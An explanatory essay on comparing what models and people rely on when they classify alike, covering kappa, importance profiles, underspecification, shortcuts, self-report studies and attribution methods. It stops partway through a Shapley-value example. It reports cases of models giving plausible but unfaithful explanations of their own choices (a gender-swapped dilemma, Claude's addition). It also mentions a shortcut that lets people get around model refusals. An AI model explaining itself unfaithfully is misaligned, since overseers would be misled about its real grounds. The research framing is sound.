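# Same answer, different reasons: comparing what models and people rely on when they classify alike

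## What does it mean to give the same answer for different reasons?

A model and a person can put a case in the same class while giving weight to different parts of it. Their agreement on that case is then a poor guide to whether they will agree on the next one. This matters because researchers usually compare artificial intelligence systems with people by counting how often both put the same cases in the same class, and they take a high count as a sign that the model judges as people do.

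In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own) a set of short moral cases, some of which pair a duty with an excuse for not meeting it. In one case, somebody asks a driver whether one isn't supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people who judged the excuse rejected it, as did every model. They then chose the main ground for their judgment from four options: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right, or morally wrong. Two of the three people chose "irrelevant", since stealing a car has no bearing on how one pays a toll, while every model chose "morally wrong".

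Scoring only the verdicts would show perfect agreement here. But if one word were changed so that the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, a person who rejected the excuse because it has nothing to do with tolls would reject it again. A model that rejected it because of the theft would no longer have that reason, and we can't tell from its first verdict what it would do. Such a case is not unusual in the study, where the strongest models matched the majority of people on almost 89% of items but gave a different mix of reasons.

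### Features, importance and profiles

A *classifier* is any procedure that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter and a person who sorts excuses into reasonable and unreasonable are both classifiers, and either can be called a "decider". A *feature* is a part or property of the input that can affect the answer, such as a word, a region of an image or a column in a table. *Label agreement* is the share of cases in which the model and the person choose the same class.

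*Feature importance* is how much a feature counts toward a decision, but the term is vague unless the measure is specified. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort the measures by what a score of zero would mean. It could mean that the feature has no statistical association with the outcome, that it adds nothing beyond the other features, that predictions get no worse without it, that the model's output does not depend on it, or that changing it in the world would not change the outcome.

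Different measures of a feature's importance can disagree. Suppose a hospital table lists each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model reads only the Celsius column. Measured by its effect on the model's output, the Fahrenheit column has zero importance. Measured by how informative each column is about the illness on its own, the two are equally important. Measured by what each column adds to the rest of the table, both score zero, because each can be calculated from the other. All three results are correct, but the first measure is the one that matters for comparing deciders, because it shows whether a decider would have answered differently if the feature had been different.

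An *importance profile* is the list of importance scores for all features, scaled to sum to one so that two deciders can be compared. In the toll-booth case, a person and a model both reject the excuse, but their profiles might differ. The person's scores might be 0.8 for the link between excuse and duty and 0.2 for the wrongdoing that the excuse reveals, while the model's might be 0.2 and 0.8.

Psychologists drew up such profiles for human judges long before anyone used them for neural networks. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) modelled a clinician's judgment as a weighted sum of the information about a patient, and wanted weights that could be compared across clinicians. His relative weight for a piece of information is β × r / R², where β is the coefficient for that information in a regression that predicts the clinician's judgments, r is its correlation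 with those judgments, and R² is the share of the variation in the judgments that the regression explains. The weights sum to one.

Hoffman also worked through a textbook case in which the choice of measure changes how important a cue appears. One cue correlates 0.4 with the judgments, a second cue doesn't correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the cues coefficients of 0.8 and −0.566, while their relative weights are 1 and 0. Read as importance, the coefficients suggest that the second cue mattered considerably to the judge, but Hoffman points out that its coefficient would be the same if the judge had never seen it.

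### Agreement and chance

Label agreement is a flawed measure because it runs high whenever one class is common, such as when a person and a model each judge 100 excuses and most of the excuses are bad.

| | Model: reasonable | Model: unreasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: reasonable** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Person: unreasonable** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cases out of 100. But two deciders who each called 90% of excuses unreasonable *at random* would both say "unreasonable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "reasonable" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement with no judgment involved. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

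κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the table, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If both deciders had split the excuses evenly between the classes, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, Cohen's first table was about two clinical psychologists who sorted people into schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged.

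Two kappas are comparable only if their chance levels are, because the formula includes the chance level. Machidon's team report a kappa of 0.857 between the best model and the human majority, at 0.889 agreement. They report 0.755 among the people themselves, at 0.881 agreement, using Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two raters. Solving each formula for the chance level gives about 0.22 for the first and 0.51 for the second. Since the raw agreement is nearly identical, most of the gap between the kappas comes from the difference in chance levels. The higher kappa therefore does not show that the model agrees with people better than people agree with one another.

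*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) scored each response by people and image classifiers as right or wrong, then used kappa to test whether the two made errors on the same images. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters here because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance alone. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that kappa depends strongly on the difference in accuracy between the two observers. Its simulations showed that kappa also changes with decision bias, an observer's tendency to favor one answer over the other. Two observers can therefore have a low kappa because they apply different thresholds to much the same evidence.

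### What drove the decision, and what someone says about it

Even a high kappa shows only that the answers agree. The obvious way to learn the reasons is to ask for them, as the toll-booth study did, but people then tend to confuse three things: what drives a decision, the cause given in an explanation, and what an observer finds convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for distinguishing two properties of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, which researchers often measure by how closely it matches what people consider important. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They worried that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, may take the explanation for the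 model's actual grounds. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a plausible explanation that does not fit a model's choices. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model went straight on, and explained that with the numbers equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Many people would accept that principle. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight on would kill the women, the model swerved. A rule of inaction does not account for both choices. An explanation citing the pedestrians' gender would have fitted both, so it would have been faithful, or at least much closer to it, but it would not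 have been plausible, because most readers would have found it a terrible reason.

Faithfulness without plausibility is less familiar but easy to produce. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can get a case wrong and explain correctly how it got there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presents a more extreme case. It discusses systems in which one component puts a model's internal activity into words and another reconstructs the activity from those words. In principle, the two components could settle on a private code in which every word stands for something definite inside the model but no human reader can understand the text.

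A useful explanation also doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly, through proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the validation of these proxies an open problem, since their results vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Mayne and colleagues used prediction as their proxy, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an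 observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They had other models guess how 18 language models would answer slightly altered cases, with and without the explanation. By this test, a model's explanation is useful but inconsistent evidence of how it decides. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the wrong guesses, depending on the model, but in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation led every guesser to the wrong answer.

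People's stated reasons are an imperfect standard for judging a model's. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites psychological work in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. Reasons also vary within one person. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had annotators decide whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither, once with the description as text and once as an image. One annotator chose "contradiction" both times but gave a different reason each time. In another pair of answers, the label changed from neutral to contradiction, but both explanations depended on whether the scene was demonstrably in Colorado.

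The stolen car example shows only that people and models justified the same verdict differently. The study compared the reasons each gave, and Machidon and colleagues caution that these stated reasons are not evidence of what caused a model's output. Testing whether different features caused the verdict requires other methods, such as attribution methods, which compute how important each input feature is to a model's output.

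### What a profile leaves out

Even if those methods worked perfectly and the two profiles matched, whether the model and the person shared their reasoning would depend on what "reasoning" means. Hoffman deliberately used "mental process" in a thin sense, to mean a functional relationship between the information that goes in and the judgment that comes out. In a thicker sense, reasoning is the series of steps by which a person or model combines the evidence. A profile describes reasoning only in the thin sense, and only partially.

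Suppose two judges diagnose an illness from the same two symptoms. One diagnoses it only if both symptoms are present, and the other diagnoses it if either is. By any even-handed measure, both judges give each symptom an importance of 0.5, yet they disagree about every patient who has exactly one symptom. Importance measures how much a feature matters, but not which direction it pushes the judgment or how it works together with other features. That is why Hoffman presented a second family of models alongside the weighted sum, in which the meaning of one item can depend on another.

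Two procedures can take different steps even if they always give the same answer. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which both sort lists. Quicksort splits the list around a chosen element, while Mergesort sorts each half and then merges them. The output is identical for every list, so no measure based only on inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude says it carried the one, which is plausible but wrong. A schoolchild who does carry the one relies on the same four digits and reaches the same total by different steps.

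Some tests of faithfulness nevertheless rely on the assumption that answers reveal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature depends on this premise, which they named the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state it without defending it. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that it fails for language models, which can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and they cite evidence that models with comparable predictive performance can give substantially different explanations. The sorting procedures illustrate a clearer problem. The assumption is true almost by definition in Hoffman's thin sense of process, provided that "the same predictions" means the same on every possible input, but it is false in the thicker sense. Experiments comparing models with people also cover only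 a few hundred or a few thousand cases, on which deciders with quite different profiles may happen to give the same answers.

Matching profiles are therefore weaker evidence than matching reasoning, but researchers can measure them, and they bear on untested cases. The next questions are whether the profiles of models and people differ when their answers agree, whether any difference matters or is just a harmless alternative way of reaching the same answer, and whether training can remove it.

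## Why can different weightings produce the same classifications?

Different weightings often produce the same classifications because features relevant to the same question tend to be correlated. Suppose a teacher and a model each decide whether student essays pass, based on the strength of the argument, the clarity of the writing and the length. Both use standardised scores for each feature, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. They each multiply the scores by their own weights, add up the results and pass the essay if the total is above zero.

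| | Argument | Clarity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher's weights** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Model's weights** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weights are positive and sum to one, so they can also serve as importance profiles. Most of the teacher's weight is on the argument, while most of the model's is on length.

### How often the two agree

Label agreement depends on how closely the two scores go together. Write w for the teacher's weights, v for the model's, and R for the table of correlations between the features. The scores then correlate at

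r = w′Rv / √(w′Rw · v′Rv)

To get w′Rv, multiply each of the teacher's weights by each of the model's weights and by the correlation between the two features concerned, then add up the nine products. If the features jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of essays that get the same label from both is

label agreement = 1 − arccos(r) / π

*Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives this formula geometrically for two simple classifiers. Each essay can be drawn as a point on a plane, and each decider's pass mark as a straight line through the middle. With suitable scaling, the essays spread evenly in all directions and the lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The deciders disagree only about essays in two opposite wedges between the lines, each with an angle of arccos(r). Since the full circle is 2π, the two wedges together contain a fraction arccos(r)/π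 of the essays.

Now let every pair of features correlate at 0.9, as they might if good writers tend to do well on all three. Multiplying the weights that both deciders give to the same feature yields 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21. All nine products of weights sum to 1, so the six that pair different features sum to 0.79, and the correlation shrinks these by a factor of 0.9:

- w′Rv = 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.921
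- w′Rw = v′Rv = 0.46 + 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.946
- r = 0.921 / 0.946 = 0.9736
- label agreement = 1 − 0.230 / 3.142 = 0.927

The same steps give the other rows of the table below. The last column covers only clear cases, the roughly one-third of essays that the teacher scores more than one standard deviation from the pass mark.

| Correlation between features | Correlation between scores | Label agreement | Agreement on clear cases |
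|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.872 | 84% | 99% |
| 0 | 0.457 | 65% | 78% |

Agreement ranges from 65% to 93% even though each decider's weights stay the same. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal the difference in weights either. Each decider passes half the essays, so chance agreement is 50%, which still leaves the top row with a kappa of 0.85.

Different weightings can produce the same classifications mainly because the features are correlated. When well-argued essays are usually also clear and long, deciders that rely on different features will classify most essays the same way. At a correlation of 0.9, even a teacher who considered only the argument and a model that considered only length would agree on 86% of essays.

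Reducing each score to pass or fail hides more of the difference. An essay with 1.5 for argument, 0.5 for clarity and 0.1 for length gets 1.06 from the teacher and 0.36 from the model. Both pass the essay, although the model's score is much closer to the pass mark.

The choice of test cases matters too. A long essay with a weak argument, scoring −1 for argument, 0 for clarity and 1 for length, forces the two to disagree:

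- Teacher: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.5, a fail
- Model: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.5, a pass

When the features are uncorrelated, argument and length are at least this far apart in about one essay in six. At a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about one in 130,000. Milder conflicts are more common, but a random test of 20 essays would still have a 22% chance of showing no disagreement.

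Researchers who study animal vision have the same problem. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, note that experiments on rats rarely use more than 100 object conditions. With so few, it is hard to rule out that the rats succeed by using a trivial cue, such as a difference in average brightness between two objects.

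### Many good models

Psychologists noticed decades ago that changing the weights in a linear model has little effect on its predictions. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, begins with a single standardised predictor. Using a weight a instead of the best weight β loses (β − a)² of the variance in the outcome. When the best weight is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1 loses at most 1% of the variance.

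Wainer considered k independent predictors and gave each a weight of 0.5. If the best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, the expected loss is k/48 of the variance, or about 6% for three predictors. (The paper gives k/96 because of an error in the integral.) Wainer also cites a 1938 proof by Wilks that with enough positively correlated predictors, practically any weighting gives the same prediction.

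Random weights can predict almost as well as an expert's. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. Linear models of the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.31 on average with the later diagnoses. Dawes and a colleague then built 10,000 models with random weights, keeping only the sign of each weight fixed, and the average correlation was 0.30. A judge's accuracy may therefore tell us very little about the judge's weights beyond their signs.

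Different weightings can produce similar labels even when the predictors are uncorrelated. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y then correlate at 0.80, which gives 80% label agreement by the formula above. But the weights need matching signs, so this result wouldn't apply to a decider that counted a strong argument against an essay.

Equally accurate models may even use different features. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considers choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations, any two of which share only one variable, and asks which is better, since each implies that different variables are important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. He also found the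 effect in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three features, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Noise in the data increases the number of good models. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), researchers have proved for specific cases that data from noisy processes tend to allow many models of about equal accuracy.

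In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when developers deploy such models. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training.

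Their genetic example closely resembles the essays. Linear models can predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. Developers therefore keep one variant from each cluster and drop the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models with different choices of variant, and all performed similarly on British test data. Performance varied far more on people classed as non-British in the data, and a model's rank on the British data poorly predicted its rank on the non-British data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

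Similar effects have been found in neural networks. Fifty copies of an image classifier, trained identically except for the random seed, all scored about 76% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The standard deviation between copies was 0.1 percentage points on the original images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions.

Two copies also disagreed on 51% of images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ImageNet images of the same kinds of objects. Part of that increase comes from more errors, because accuracy on ObjectNet was 26% and two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers. The variation on pixelated images is better evidence that the copies had learned to rely on different things.

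### Shortcuts

Whether a difference in weights is harmless depends on why the features are correlated. A model can use a patient's temperature in either Celsius or Fahrenheit, because each can be calculated from the other. The correlation between essay length and quality depends on how students write, so a model that relies on length could stop agreeing with people who rely on quality if students began to write differently.

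A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so a rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would classify every picture correctly. Testing on more pictures of the same kind therefore can't distinguish the three rules. People generally go by shape, but the network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

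People can also be misled about animals when they infer a humanlike strategy from humanlike performance. In one experiment, which a colleague described to Geirhos and colleagues, rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of color. This was surprising because rats have poor color vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint.

A shortcut breaks down under *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how features and labels go together. In the essay example with correlations of 0.9, suppose students discover that the model rewards length and pad their essays until length no longer correlates with argument or clarity, which still correlate at 0.9 with each other. If each feature's average and spread stay the same, agreement between teacher and model falls from 93% to 72%, although neither has changed its weights. If the weakest writers pad the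 most, so that length correlates at −0.5 with both other features, agreement falls to 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Models can come to rely on a shortcut in two ways. D'Amour and colleagues describe one, in which the shortcut makes the model more accurate on the training data. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have been based on information missing from the image, so the most accurate model for those images had to use the ink. Retraining the model the same way would reproduce this flaw.

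In an underspecified procedure, by contrast, the shortcut only does as well as the intended features, and retraining may remove it or produce a different one. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with BERT, an early language model. They trained it five times from scratch, then adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly each model associated professions with women or men and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models thus relied on gender stereotypes much more than others that did the task about equally well.

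Shortcuts also occur in newer language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models learned to associate the grammatical form of a text with its subject area, and that people could exploit this to get around a model's refusals. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers could not confirm what data those models were trained on. The study also did not test models that reason step by step before answering.

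### When agreement does constrain the weights

High agreement is more informative about the weights when the features are independent and the cases are varied. The formula then no longer depends on the correlations between features, and arccos(r) is the angle between the two sets of weights when each set is drawn as an arrow. Agreement of 95% implies an angle of 5% of 180 degrees, or 9 degrees. A model within 9 degrees of the teacher could not give length a weight above 0.2. But if the features were correlated at 0.9, a model with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would exceed 95% agreement even though length was its most important feature.

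This also holds for distributions other than the bell curve. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, study a broad family that includes the uniform distribution over any convex region. They proved that if the features are uncorrelated and equally spread, two linear classifiers disagree at a rate of at least a constant times the angle between their weights. They also proved that most disagreements lie close to the decision boundary, so borderline cases are much better than clear ones for testing whether two deciders use different weights.

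Nonlinear models have no such simple formula, but they too can agree on cases while apparently relying on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets. It then compared them on cases where all five predicted the same class, using SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features. In 35% of comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one.

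Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the difference, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The gap of 0.26 between those averages shrank to 0.08 with another attribution method, LIME, on five of the datasets. In another experiment, retraining a tree-based model with a new seed left its attributions unchanged, probably because the program, XGBoost, uses no randomness at its default settings, so the experiment was comparing a model with itself. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions more generally that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

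Some importance measures can differ between models that agree on every possible input, as *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) demonstrates with a pair of trees. Suppose an essay passes only if it has both a sound argument and clear writing, and each occurs independently in half of all essays. One tree checks the argument first and another checks clarity first, but they pass the same essays. A common measure scores each feature by how much checking it reduces the mix of passes and fails (the Gini impurity). It assigns one-third of the importance to whichever feature the tree checks first and two-thirds to the other, so the two trees get opposite profiles.

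Measures that depend only on a model's outputs avoid this problem. With these measures, if the features are independent, agreement between any two classifiers, linear or not, limits how much their importance scores can differ. One such measure is the share of cases in which replacing a feature's value with a random one changes the label. Two classifiers that agree on 95% of cases disagree on 5% of the original cases and 5% of the altered ones, because altering one independent feature produces cases just as typical as the originals. Where the classifiers agree both before and after the replacement, either both labels change or neither does. Their importance scores for a feature can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points.

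Correlated features undermine this argument, because replacing only an essay's length creates combinations of features that the original test hardly covered. The limit is also too loose to be useful with very many features. For example, replacing a single pixel rarely changes how a model labels a photograph, so two image classifiers could rely on entirely different pixels without any score differing by 10 points.

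## How do we find out what a person or a model relied on?

The essay example specified the teacher's and the model's weights. A real teacher's weights are unknown, perhaps even to the teacher, and no number inside a neural network is labeled "weight on length". Researchers can find out what mattered in two ways, which often give different results. They can ask the person or model, which gives *stated importance*, or work it out from how the answers vary with the cases, which gives *inferred importance*.

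### Asking people to mark or rank what mattered

To find out what people relied on when classifying a text, researchers usually ask them to highlight words. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to decide whether short press excerpts were news or opinion. The readers then highlighted the words that had led to their choice, using yellow, orange or red to show how important each was. Highlights record what readers consider, after answering, to be the reasons for their answer. They can't show reasons that aren't words on the page, such as the absence of opinions in an excerpt classified as news.

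How closely people seem to match a model can depend on what they are asked to do. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) compared the areas that an attribution method highlighted for an image classifier with three kinds of maps from people. People classified photographs while a camera tracked their spontaneous gaze, deliberately pointed their gaze at the relevant areas, or drew around those areas by hand. For single objects, the hand-drawn areas were the most similar to the classifier's. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze was the least similar.

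When cases are described by a list of attributes, people can be asked to rank the attributes by how much they relied on them. In *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*, Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues (2022) showed students and professionals 30 imaginary research collaborations, each described by 16 attributes, and afterwards had them rank the attributes. A ranking gives the order of the attributes but not their weights. Our teacher, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would produce the same ranking as a colleague with weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

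### Hiding parts of an image and tracking gaze

A technique called Bubbles avoids asking for reasons at all. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, taught 45 students to recognise ten faces, then covered the faces with a grey mask that had holes in random places. One group named the person, another judged the sex and a third judged whether the face had an expression. The number of holes was set so that people were right 75% of the time. For each spot on the face, the researchers then calculated

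importance = (correct trials on which the spot was visible) / (all trials on which it was visible)

A spot that makes no difference scores about 0.75, and a helpful one scores higher. At the finest level of detail, people used the eyes, mouth and chin to identify a face, but mainly the mouth to detect an expression. The researchers also ran the procedure on a computer program that used whatever varied most between the images. The program's map only partly matched the human ones, so people were not simply using all the available information.

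Bubbles takes hundreds of trials per person. It shows which parts of a face help when most of the face is hidden, and these may not be the parts people use when they see the whole face. Because it computes a ratio for each spot separately, it can also miss two features that help only together.

The ClickMe game is much quicker. In *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018), players painted the most informative parts of a photograph while a neural network tried to recognise the object from the painted parts alone. This produced 472,946 maps from 1,235 players. But players saw the object's name above the picture, so the maps record what they thought would help somebody else recognise it. On animals, players nearly always painted the face, even for snakes. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) notes that the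 maps mostly cover the object rather than its surroundings, which may be partly due to the rules of the game.

Linsley and colleagues checked that the painted parts are useful. Other people had about half a second to say whether a partly hidden picture contained an animal. They reached their best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible when those were pixels that ClickMe players had favoured. When the researchers instead revealed the areas that draw people's attention when they have no task, accuracy kept rising until the whole image was visible.

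Eye tracking has the advantage that people don't have to explain anything. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used webcam recordings of people searching a paragraph for the answer to a question. Each word's share of the total reading time serves as its importance score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, reading time scored about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German at picking out the words of the correct answer.

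Gaze does poorly here partly because it is better evidence of where people searched than of what decided their answer. Readers must look at many words to find the few they need. The time they take also reflects difficulty, since the longer people spent on a text, the more likely they were to answer wrongly. With photographs, Müller and colleagues point out that people can recognise a type of scene at a glance, before moving their eyes. Their eyes then go to faces, to the centre of the image and to places where they expect an object that turns out not to be there.

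### Inferring weights from many judgments

Regression, which Hoffman used on clinicians, infers the weights from the judgments. To use it on the teacher, a researcher would invent essays in which argument, clarity and length vary independently, have the teacher mark them, and regress the marks on the three features. The coefficients would be near 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the teacher only passed or failed each essay, the researcher could still recover the ratios between the weights, which is all that an importance profile requires. Management researchers call this method *policy capturing*. Because the cases are invented, the researcher can remove the correlations between features that let different weightings produce the same labels.

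Conjoint analysis, which comes from marketing, does much the same with choices between options. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, gave people 14 sets of three imaginary high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. From the choices they estimated how much each person valued each level of each attribute, and then calculated

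weight of an attribute = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) / (sum of these differences over all attributes)

The result depends on the range of levels the researcher chose. Suppose the best and worst graduation rates differ by 4 points in value, and the differences for the other six attributes add up to 12. The weight on graduation rate is then 4/16, or 25%. If the schools had covered only half that range, a person with the same preferences would have had a weight of 2/14, or 14%, assuming value rises in a straight line with graduation rate.

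Regression can't find a feature that nobody included, and it usually assumes that people add up weighted features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), that assumption fitted only 40% of participants. The others used simpler rules, such as deciding on one attribute. Regression also needs plenty of data. In the study by Pizzo and colleagues, a regression for one respondent would have to estimate 16 attribute weights and an intercept from only 30 ratings.

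### Do people know their own reasons?

In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

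Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Even if that defends introspection, it doesn't help anyone who wants an importance profile from self-reports, because a profile is a claim about causes.

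People also explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people which of two faces they found more attractive. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on 13% of these trials, and on 26% by the most generous count. Some of the reasons they gave cited features that only the rejected face had. Raters found the explanations for the swapped faces just as confident and detailed as those for real choices, so confidence and detail are weak evidence that an explanation is true.

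Still, both experiments concern influences that people had little reason to consider. Self-reports are more accurate when people see the attributes listed, though how much more accurate is disputed. Cash and Oppenheimer found average correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 between stated and inferred weights, and the two sets of weights implied different schools in 16% to 21% of decisions. Because the inferred weights contain error, even simulated people who knew their weights perfectly had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants in the same study. Morris and colleagues had people choose between homes or films with nine attributes and found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86.

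The two sets of figures aren't comparable. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, checking whether those who said they gave it more weight really did. Morris and colleagues checked whether the attributes each person rated highly were the ones that counted in that person's choices. If nearly everybody cares more about a home's size than its decor, somebody who just repeats the common view will score well on Morris and colleagues' test and badly on Cash and Oppenheimer's. But common views can't fully explain the accuracy Morris and colleagues found, because they also paid observers to guess each person's weights from that person's choices, and the observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices.

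### Attribution methods for models

We can recompute a model's score for any altered input, which makes several more methods possible. The example essay scored 1.5 for argument, 0.5 for clarity and 0.1 for length. The model weighted these scores by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, added them to get 0.36, and passed the essay.

An *input gradient* is how fast the score changes when one feature changes slightly. For this model the gradients are the weights, so length is the most important feature. In a neural network the gradients differ from one input to the next. For each input, software computes all of them by working backwards once from the output to the input.

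*Occlusion* removes a feature and records how far the score falls. If we remove a feature by replacing it with its average value, 0, the score falls by 0.15 for argument, 0.15 for clarity and 0.06 for length. By this measure, length is the least important feature. Both results are correct. The model is most sensitive to length, but this essay is close to average length, so its length contributed little to the pass. *Gradient × input*, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, gives the same three numbers as occlusion here, though not in general.

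Occlusion runs into trouble when features work together. Suppose another model judges essays on argument and clarity, and its estimated chance of a pass depends on which of the two strengths an essay has:

| Strengths present | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Argument only | 30% |
| Clarity only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

If an essay has both strengths, removing the argument lowers the chance by 50 points and removing the clarity lowers it by 40. Because occlusion counts their joint effect twice, these drops add up to 90 points, although the two strengths together raised the chance by only 60.

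*Shapley values*, which come from game theory and underlie SHAP, fix this by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes:

- Argument adds 30 − 10 = 20 points if it comes first and 70 − 20 = 50 if it comes second, for an average of 35.
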